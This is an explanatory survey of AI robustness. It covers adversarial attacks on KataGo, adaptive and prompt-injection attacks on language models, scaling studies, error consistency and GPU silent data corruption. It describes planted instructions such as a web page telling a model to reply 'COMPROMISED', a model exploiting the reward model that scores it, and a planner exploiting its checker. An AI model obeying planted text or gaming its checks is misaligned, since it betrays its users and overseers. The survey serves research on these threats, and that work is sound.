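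More search helped every defender, but by very different amounts. It almost eliminated one new attack on the nine-round defender. It also works well against the gift, which Wu describes as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. Search helps less against rings because the capture can come many moves later. Sixteen times as much search reduced the larger ring's win rate only from 75% to 56%. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the first study's website, lists games in which KataGo missed the right move even with a billion visits.

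### Why the ring attack keeps returning

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Defending against new attacks is harder because rings vary in size, in what they contain and in how many empty points surround them. People see these as versions of one idea, but a network that has learned to handle some combinations may fail on others. Rings are also rare when KataGo plays itself, so ordinary training supplies few examples. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could learn from.

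In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker beat their hybrid in 23.9% of games and a purely convolutional network in 70.4%. The hybrid clearly judged rings better, but the researchers did not train a new attacker against it. The earlier defences also did well against the original attacker and failed only against new ones.

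In an interview published by the Go website Go Magic in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly, but called the underlying problem "still unsolved" because no one knows how to make a network reliable on every kind of ring.

KataGo has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. They may also handle rings better, but stronger ordinary play is poor evidence of that, since the 2022 version was already superhuman when it lost.

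### Language models and attackers who adapt

Tests of language models show a similar difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a defending model together with an attacking one. Attacks that adapted to the model generally succeeded more often than a fixed set of harmful prompts, though part of the increase came from giving some attackers full access to the model. The trained defender still resisted adaptive attacks much better than the other defences in the comparison.

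*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against malicious text in the material that AI agents read. These agents are language models that can use tools such as email. AutoDojo repeats its search for attacks against whatever defence the developers have installed, so it can also attack a detector trained partly on its earlier attacks. The paper argues that this favours the attacker, who "always moves last".

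The two strongest defences in the test restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a rule might allow an agent to take a payment's account number from the user's request but not from an email. This protects the agent even when it fails to recognise an attack, although a legitimate task may sometimes need information from a blocked source. The researchers ran the full evaluation only once, so small differences between defences could be due to chance.

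### Whether small changes are a realistic threat

Critics of the pixel experiments object that few real attackers have to keep their changes tiny. Someone who wants to fool a number-plate camera can cover the plate with mud. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that real attackers have many more options, and cites 2018 work by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that lists some of them. Attackers can rotate an image, stick a patch on an object, or search through real photographs for one that the system gets wrong. A written label can be enough to mislead CLIP.

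The case against treating a RobustBench score as a general measure of security is strong. Researchers have found that making a model more resistant to one kind of attack can make it less resistant to another. A clinic that gave up 8.5 points of accuracy to use a robust classifier could still be vulnerable to an attacker who cropped the image.

Small changes make a useful minimum test, because a change too small to see should not alter the correct diagnosis. A system that fails against small changes must also fail against an attacker who can make both small and large ones, but passing the test shows much less, because the system may still fail against large changes.

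The best reply to the critics is that training can find a model's errors as an attacker would, even if nobody intends an attack. Developers often train a language model to raise the scores its answers get from a second network, called a reward model. Suppose one answer in a million is bad but gets the top score. A tester who checks 1,000 random answers will probably never see one of these mistakes. But if training in effect searches ten million answers for the highest score, it will almost certainly find some of them and make the language model more likely to produce them.

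The risk depends on how one system uses another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates it high when a model learns from another model's scores, and low to medium when a model only imitates examples. A one-off check after training is harder to exploit because the model cannot keep trying until it passes. These ratings are judgements, not experimental results.

This reply justifies testing for worst-case errors, but not a limit of four grey levels. A language model in training can produce any text, much as a Go player can make any legal move. The Go experiments are therefore better evidence for the reply than the pixel experiments. They show that a system with a strong average record, even with extensive search, can still make mistakes that a much weaker opponent learns to find through training.

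The Go attackers could query a fixed opponent as often as they liked. A commercial service could remove these advantages by limiting queries, watching for repeated failures and updating its model. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change as the attacker learns. Such measures would make an attack harder to find, but they may do little once someone has found it, since the original ring attack also worked on other Go programs and people could carry it out by hand.

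## Whether larger systems fail less

Developers make AI systems more capable by adding parameters, training data or computing time. Such systems may also fail less, in any of three senses. They may fail on a smaller share of tasks. They may do better on their worst inputs, including those an attacker finds. Or they may cause less total harm, even though people use better systems more often and supervise them less. Each of these can be true without the others. KataGo, for example, was superhuman at ordinary Go but still lost to attackers, and more search reduced those losses without ending them.

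### Garrabrant's three tests

Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) describes three ways a change in capability can break a design meant to keep an AI safe.

A design may work only if the system is not too powerful. Suppose a hospital rewards an AI for shortening its waiting list and forbids it to delete names. A weak system books appointments more efficiently, but a stronger one might discover that patients withdraw if it sends them confusing letters. Garrabrant suggests checking for this problem by imagining that the system fully maximises whatever it pursues.

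A design may also work only if the system is powerful enough. Garrabrant gives the example of an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. This works if the predictions are perfect, but errors compound when one prediction builds on another. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and a plan relies on 50 of them, all 50 are right only about 8% of the time.

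Finally, a design may depend on two parts being about equally capable, such as a planner and a checker that looks for flaws in its plans. If the planner improves faster, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses, much as a language model can learn to exploit the reward model that scores its answers.

Garrabrant expects capabilities to rise quickly, so a design that works today may soon have to control a much stronger system. But he concedes that robustness to scale is very difficult, and that developers may have to use designs without it and avoid pushing them too far. One commenter was less worried about weak components, because developers can measure whether a component is good enough, and thought that two copies of a model one training step apart would usually be about equally capable. Another commenter replied that the two sides of a contest may need different skills, and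 a training step could improve one much more than the other.

Adam Shimi's *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* (2022) examines what happens when an AI system or a safety method is weaker than expected, a question Shimi at first saw little use in asking. Some researchers argue that solving interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would be enough to make AI safe. They reason that if people could see everything an AI was planning, they could stop every dangerous plan. But if their tools missed some of its plans, one of those could be dangerous. The argument therefore requires almost perfect interpretability, and Shimi does not think researchers can be confident enough of achieving that to neglect other approaches.

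A commenter objected that no safety method works if people carry it out badly. Shimi replied that the criticism was of relying entirely on one method, and that imperfect interpretability could still be valuable alongside other work. Shimi's test is therefore good for finding weak points in an argument, but it cannot show how well a partly successful method would work.

### Larger image classifiers under attack

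Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much scale helps image classifiers that have had adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of the small CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts error from the size of the model and its training set:

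error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality.

The researchers also used the formula to train better models. According to the formula, the previous best network was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. With the same computation, a network less than a third of the size scored about one percentage point higher. With more computation, their best model reached 73.7%.

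To check whether the predicted ceiling came from a fault in the formula, three of the researchers and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled this model. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and in some the attack had created a clear picture of something else. If people got all the other test pictures right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 pictures, the estimate for people rises to 96.5% and the model's score to 79.5%.

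The match is suggestive, but the human sample was very small, just three members of the research team, and the attack had targeted the network, not human vision. The team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model used. This estimate is a very long extrapolation, and a better training method could change it.

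Scale has also helped with larger pictures. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 ImageNet model with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. It scored 71% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4 grey levels, compared with 62% for the best model listed on RobustBench.

### Attack and defence in language models

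Classifiers built from language models improve less reliably with size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising spam. Its main attack added ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a text and adjusted them until the model gave the wrong answer.

Among models with no training against attacks, the larger ones were sometimes much harder to attack. On the task of judging whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

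Adversarial training worked at every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, although each example took more compute to process. Larger models also resisted the attack better when the attacker put the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning.

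For spam, Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 at every model size, which means that doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed. With a slope of 0.7, for instance, the attacker would need only 62% more.

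The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, because larger models took more resources to attack than smaller ones when the same resources went into defence. If that continues, defence could eventually take fewer resources than attack. But the comparison covers only one kind of defence and one kind of attack, and the Go experiments showed that a defence can become much less effective when the attacker switches to a new method.

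### More time to reason

Developers can also give a trained model more computation for each answer. Reasoning models use it to write out intermediate steps before they reply. Zaremba and colleagues varied how long two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on each problem. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which an attacker controlled and used to try to make the model answer 42. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained instructions to reply "COMPROMISED".

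In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against the attacks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually reduces it. Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information, because the rules for those requests are less precise and attackers could often find a wording that didn't clearly break them. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but the model must still have been given the rule and be able to tell its instructions from the material it is reading.

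*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 openly available models, with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest setting and 75% at the longest. Again, more reasoning made little difference to how models responded to harmful requests.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted failures anywhere in the reasoning, not just in the final answer. One model's score on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such token is 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000.

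How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to steal a secret password, the damage occurs as soon as the password appears in reasoning that the attacker can read, while a planted instruction may do no damage if the model goes on to reject it. Hiding the reasoning only partly helps, because some models use tools such as web services while they reason.

Extra reasoning may also add more robustness to models that are already robust, for instance because of adversarial training, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025).

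### Wrong answers instead of no answer

Accuracy alone can be misleading even when no one is attacking the system. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. It sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, with refusals and text that did not answer the question counted as avoidant.

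Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. Suppose a small model answers 30% of questions correctly, avoids 60% and gets 10% wrong, while a large one answers 60% correctly, avoids 10% and gets 30% wrong. The large model gives twice as many correct answers but three times as many wrong ones.

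Whether that is worse depends on what the answer is for. A wrong drug dose is much more dangerous than no answer, while a wrong anagram hardly matters. Much of the older models' avoidance was text that made no sense as an answer, rather than caution. Nonsense is at least easy to notice, whereas people often accepted wrong answers when Zhou and colleagues asked them to check the models' work.

Most of the improvement came on hard questions. The models could add very long numbers and still get a simple sum wrong, so no level of difficulty was free of errors. They did become less sensitive to how people phrased a question. The study left out reasoning models, which may behave differently. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar mistakes by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other later models, but these examples don't show how often the mistakes occur.

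More recent evidence comes from AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released over two years on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, but their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. One part of it measures whether repeated attempts at the same task have the same result:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

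Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent can therefore become more accurate but less consistent, for example by going from never succeeding at a hard task to succeeding half the time.

### Systematic and erratic errors

Suppose one model gets the same 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong on every run, while another has a 20% chance of getting each question wrong on any run. Both are 80% accurate. Taking the majority answer from eleven independent runs would leave the first model's error rate at 20% and cut the second's to about 1%.

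Models make both erratic and shared errors in medicine. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) ran twelve models three times each on an educational assessment task, and several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), models from different companies gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Repeating a test can expose erratic errors even if nobody knows the right answer, but not errors that every run and every model share.

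The distinction also matters for powerful AI, because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal is a different danger from one that behaves unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore split the errors of several models into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Their main measure is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

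incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But longer attempts were also less coherent than shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

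*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the evidence on model size. On multiple-choice questions, the measure used in that evidence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. An improved model often gives fewer wrong answers, so the ratio can rise even if the model answers more consistently.

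Suppose a small model always gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and has a 20% chance of error on each of the rest. It averages 60 errors, of which 10 are departures from its usual answer, so its incoherence is 10/60, or 17%. A larger model always gets 10 wrong and has a 10% chance of error on each of the other 90. It averages 19 errors, of which 9 are departures, so its incoherence is 47%, even though its answers vary slightly less than the small model's.

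Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, and found that the largest model was more consistent than the smallest in all three families they examined. The claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions therefore looks weak. The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, because accuracy was similar for longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

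Graham and colleagues also asked 16 commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, 175 clear questions 20 times each. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible for 71% to 94% of the questions. The test counts only obvious contradictions, so it doesn't prove that the models are consistent in general. Further training can undo this consistency. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained to write insecure code gave several incompatible accounts of what it was.

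A model that behaves less erratically is not always safer, because it can be consistently wrong. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and warn that systematic error could dominate if developers train a capable model towards the wrong goal. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun made a systematic error. Averaging several attempts reduces erratic errors, but an agent that has already sent a payment may not be able to reverse it and try again.

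### Failures per task and total harm

Suppose a company replaces the AI system that answers its customers' emails. With the old system, employees read every draft and caught 90% of the bad ones. The new system makes fewer mistakes, so the company uses it for more emails, stops checking its drafts and lets it issue refunds.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per day | 1 million | 20 million |
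| Bad replies written | 2% | 0.5% |
| Bad replies caught | 90% | None |
| Bad replies sent per day | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Average cost of each | $5 | $20 |
| Total harm per day | $10,000 | $2 million |

The failure rate has fallen by three quarters, but total harm is 200 times greater. To keep harm at $10,000 a day, the new system could write at most one bad reply in 40,000.

If the company had only sent more emails, while keeping the checks and refund limits, total harm would have risen to $50,000 a day, but harm per email would have fallen from 1 cent to a quarter of a cent. Many people would consider that an improvement, because the company would also help many more customers. With the new powers and no checks, harm per email rises to 10 cents. Expansion also requires more chips, some of which may compute wrongly, and more code, which may contain more bugs.

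A falling average error rate can also hide a group of users who benefit less. Suppose a larger model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% for emails in standard English but only from 15% to 12% for those in a dialect. Both groups get fewer errors, but the error rate for dialect emails goes from 1.5 to 2.4 times the rate for standard English. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) proposes tracking this ratio as computation grows, and does so with 255 models trained for the purpose.

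The average cost of a failure is a poor guide to the worst one. If one of the new system's 100,000 bad replies in a day issued a $5 million refund, that day's harm would rise from $2 million to about $7 million, but the failure rate would stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of harm out of their combined reliability score and report it separately, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a rare disaster.

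## Hardware faults in experiments and in large computing fleets

Most of the evidence on hardware faults in AI systems concerns GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic. Training a large language model can occupy more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. The GPUs combine their results at every training step, so an error on one can spread to all the others.

A transient fault happens once, on a healthy chip, for example when a cosmic ray flips a stored bit (a 0 or 1). A permanent fault comes from a lasting physical defect, such as a wire stuck at 0. An intermittent fault also comes from a lasting defect, but causes errors only under certain conditions. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a partly degraded transistor can pass its signal on slightly late. At some voltages and clock speeds the signal still arrives in time, but at others the next circuit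 reads the wrong value. Such defects may arise during manufacture and slip past the factory's tests, or develop as the chip ages.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data and checks the data against them whenever a program reads the block. The most common codes can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) notes that three or more wrong bits can go undetected.

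Check bits reveal only whether a number has changed since the memory stored it. When a circuit multiplies two numbers, the product is new, so there is no earlier copy to compare it with. If the product is wrong, the memory calculates check bits for the wrong number and preserves it. Catching the error requires doing some of the arithmetic again.

### What one flipped bit can do

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Many AI systems store numbers in a format called bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits:

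value = ± (1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For the number 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping a single bit gives these results:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |

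Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1%.

In numbers of 2 or more, the highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it instead reduces the number almost to zero. For a number from 1 up to 2, flipping that bit produces either infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a code for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN can quickly spread through a whole training run. Training software usually checks for NaNs.

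### Faults injected into training

Each step of training has a forward pass, which computes the network's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes gradients showing how each parameter affected the error. The software then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

Altenbernd and colleagues trained small language models on one GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final loss. The loss also depended on how often they injected faults. For one damaging bit, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step in ten, and 4.33 with faults in one step in 100. With faults in one step in 1,000, it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

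Tyagi and colleagues carried out 7,664 complete training runs on two small GPT-2 models. They simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded the wrong values that its protections missed. They then inserted similar errors into real training runs, each with one faulty GPU among 16. Depending on the model and the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs produced a model that predicted text about as well as normal. Errors that occurred in at most one of every 100 training steps had no detectable effect on how well the model predicted text.

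The results for the smaller model show how much the number format matters. FP16 has fewer exponent bits and more fraction bits than bfloat16, and FP8 uses only eight bits in total.

| Number format | Normal model | Worse model | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because nearly all the FP8 runs that finished produced normal models. But FP8 runs also crashed most often. A developer might prefer FP16 to avoid wasting computing time, or FP8 to reduce the risk of releasing a damaged model, since a crash is obvious.

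Some damage was hard to detect because the loss settled only slightly too high to set off an alarm, or looked normal while the parameters drifted away from those of the fault-free model. Tyagi and colleagues tested some of the models that still predicted text normally and found that these scored lower than fault-free models on questions about children's stories and on a test of ambiguous pronouns. The share of truly unharmed runs may therefore be lower than 57% to 76%.

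### Where an error does the most harm

The injection studies disagree about which part of the calculation is most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass mostly faded, while errors in the backward pass did lasting harm because they corrupted the gradients. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass caused many crashes, while errors in the gradients for the parameters did little harm. One likely reason is that Tyagi and colleagues averaged these gradients over 16 GPUs, which diluted the faulty GPU's contribution, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU.

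*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an exception to the rule that forward errors fade. Language models interpret each word by drawing on other words, through a process called attention. The model computes a "query" for each word and a "key" for each word it might draw on, then compares them to determine how much to draw on each one. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, but they left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused a larger jump in the loss that soon faded.

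These errors are hard to notice because the conversion produces shares that add up to 1 however wrong the query is, so the output stays a normal size. But the model draws on the wrong words, and training then adjusts its parameters on that basis. A developer who watches only for jumps in the loss would miss the errors that do the most lasting damage.

Differences in measurement may account for part of the disagreement. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, and the final losses of their fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005. In the Berlin study by Altenbernd and colleagues, the fault-free runs varied by about 0.006. This variation could have hidden a small lasting effect, though the study did find that the parameters changed in every run with injected faults.

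A common safeguard can also make matters worse. If the gradients are too large in total, training software shrinks them all by the same factor:

factor = limit / total size

This usually limits the damage from an extremely large gradient. But if an error makes the total infinite, the factor becomes zero and the software discards every gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that one faulty GPU in a large cluster could waste a step's work by thousands of healthy ones. The parameters would still change, because the software carries over some momentum from earlier steps.

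### How realistic the injected errors are

All these findings depend on whether the injected errors resemble those of a defective chip. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by simulating a data-centre GPU down to individual logic gates. To simulate each defect, they fixed one point in the circuits at 0 or 1, ran a small test program, and compared the output with the correct one. They tested many defects and 63 programs, which took more than 3 million hours of simulation.

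About 25,000 of these simulations produced silent corruption, with roughly 600 million wrong values in total. Only 1% of the wrong values were infinite or NaN, so checking for infinities and NaNs would catch few of the errors. About half of the wrong values were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits. Fewer than 40% of those numbers had just one flipped bit, compared with 72% to 98% in earlier reports on ordinary processors.

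Exponent bits were the least likely to flip, so many real errors may be smaller than the exponent flips that caused the damage in the Berlin study. But a single defect can corrupt many values at once. Faults in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of one GPU processing unit's output.

The share of zeros may be higher than in real training because the test programs' output memory initially contained zeros, so a calculation that never ran left a zero behind. In a real training run, it might leave an old value instead. Tung and colleagues also simulated only points stuck at 0 or 1, although they argue that other defects would produce similar patterns because the errors would travel through the same circuits.

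### Training on machines with real defects

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by using chips that are known to be faulty. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software made any two healthy machines produce identical numbers, so every difference came from the defect.

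The errors were mostly small. Even in the worst step on the worst machine, the error in the gradients was 5.1% of their correct size. During training from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on the healthy one, but the faulty machines' parameters steadily drifted away from the healthy machine's.

That drift doesn't always make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also further trained an existing model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the models' answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training questions.

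One faulty machine's model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, whereas on other faulty machines the jump came early enough for the model to recover. A defect that is harmless in most runs can therefore ruin one if the loss jumps late in training.

The study has two weaknesses as a guide to real training. The machines had all failed a test, so they may not represent defects that tests miss. Comparing results more often also made errors rarer. One machine made very few errors when the researchers compared results after each part of every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. Ma and colleagues think this is because the pauses for comparison left the chips less busy.

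### Deliberate bit flips

An attacker can sometimes flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. In 2025, researchers demonstrated GPUHammer, which does this to a graphics card's memory. The main danger is on shared cards, because the attacker's program has to run on the same card as the victim's model.

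A random bit flip in a large model usually hits a bit that hardly matters. But an attacker who can flip the highest exponent bit of an important parameter may ruin the model with that one change, and the damage lasts until someone reloads the parameters. Error-correcting memory corrects most single flips, though it can reduce a card's speed and usable memory. Several flips in the same block could still go uncorrected.

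### How often silent corruption occurs

Estimating how common hardware errors are requires records from large fleets, because experiments show only what the errors do. In a July 2025 account of its data centres, Meta, Facebook's parent company, says that silent corruption now affects about one device in 1,000. Temporary bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays had fallen to about one in a million. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would contain about ten defective ones. The account gives no time period, so the figure does not show how often a defective device makes an error.

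Two papers from July 2026 describe the fleet of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for errors while the company trained its language models. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate of one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.

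Other companies report similar frequencies. Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Where possible, the table scales the records to a job on 10,000 GPUs, on the assumption that each half of ByteDance's deployment had the same number of GPU-hours.

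| Training | Incidents | Average time between incidents on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, whole deployment | 18 in 35 million GPU-hours | 8 days |
| ByteDance, first half | 13 | 6 days |
| ByteDance, second half | 5 | 15 days |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 6 in about 21 million GPU-hours | 14 days |
| Google, Gemini | One every week or two | Unknown, because the estimate comes without a number of chips |

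ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as it found them, so the fall in its rate is evidence that checking works. Because the rate fell, the average of eight days is too optimistic for a new cluster and too pessimistic for one that engineers have already screened.

Meta and ByteDance count different things. Meta's six incidents all interrupted training, and they made up only 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. Only three of the 18 incidents ByteDance recorded caused a visible failure. If Meta's training had a similar share of invisible errors, its true incident rate would have been several times higher. Nobody knows whether it did, because the companies used different chips, software and preliminary tests.

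Even ByteDance's count is a minimum. Lei and colleagues checked only some parts of the calculation, and other methods later revealed a faulty GPU that their system had missed.

### Defects that tests miss

ByteDance's other paper, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), traces the history of 23 defective GPUs. Burn-in tests, run before the GPUs entered service, caught only a quarter of them. Another quarter showed their first error within two months, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance, so a GPU that passes every test on arrival may be faulty a year later.

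Many of the defects cause errors only in particular workloads. Zheng and colleagues found one GPU that multiplied matrices wrongly only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. When they replayed the workload that had first exposed each defect, some GPUs made an error every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. By the rule of three, ruling out a defect that rare would take about 300 million replays without an error.

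Rebooting can hide a defect too. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that had been failing a memory test. It then passed every test, but the same fault returned a month later.

The two ByteDance papers seem to disagree about how well standard tests work. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier company estimate that the manufacturer's diagnostic tests find about 70% of defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests, which run artificial calculations instead of real training, miss more than 60%. When Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight machines they knew were faulty, the tests found only two.

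Lei and colleagues suggest that earlier screening explains the low result. Suppose 100 defective GPUs arrive and the tests catch 70. The 30 that enter service are the ones these tests are bad at catching, so rerunning them may find only a few. An estimate of 70% for all defective GPUs could then be consistent with 25% for those already in service. The sample was also only eight machines, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

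The papers also differ on memory. Zheng and colleagues say that error-correcting memory was not a source of silent corruption in their cases. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory, which is the kind of error that error correction should fix. They suspect that the error correction failed.

### Replay

Because artificial tests miss so many defects, ByteDance looks for faulty hardware by rerunning the actual training. When training goes wrong, the system that Zheng and colleagues built loads a recent saved copy of the model, splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares their results. A mismatch narrows the search to a small group of machines. Engineers remove that group so that training can resume within an hour, then compare its calculations in detail with a healthy group's to find the faulty GPU.

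This works only if healthy GPUs always produce identical numbers, which they normally don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of every calculation and message, which it says changes the time per step by less than 0.01%.

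Comparing the halves adds less than 4% to a replay's running time. Checking the result of every small program on the GPU would add 684%, and the extra work can also hide the fault by changing the timing. Two of ByteDance's defective GPUs made fewer errors when checked this closely, much like the machine in Ma and colleagues' study.

The system has found 40 defective GPUs, and it helps engineers tell hardware faults from the software bugs they resemble. But someone must first notice a problem, such as a jump in the loss, so the system is less useful for damage that is hard to notice, like the kind Xia and colleagues found in queries and keys.

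### Checksums

Continuous monitoring needs cheaper checks. Suppose a GPU multiplies these two matrices:

| | Matrix A | Matrix B | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Row 2 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by those two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. A correct product has rows with the same totals, as here, where 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. If the GPU had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would have added up to 42 and exposed the error.

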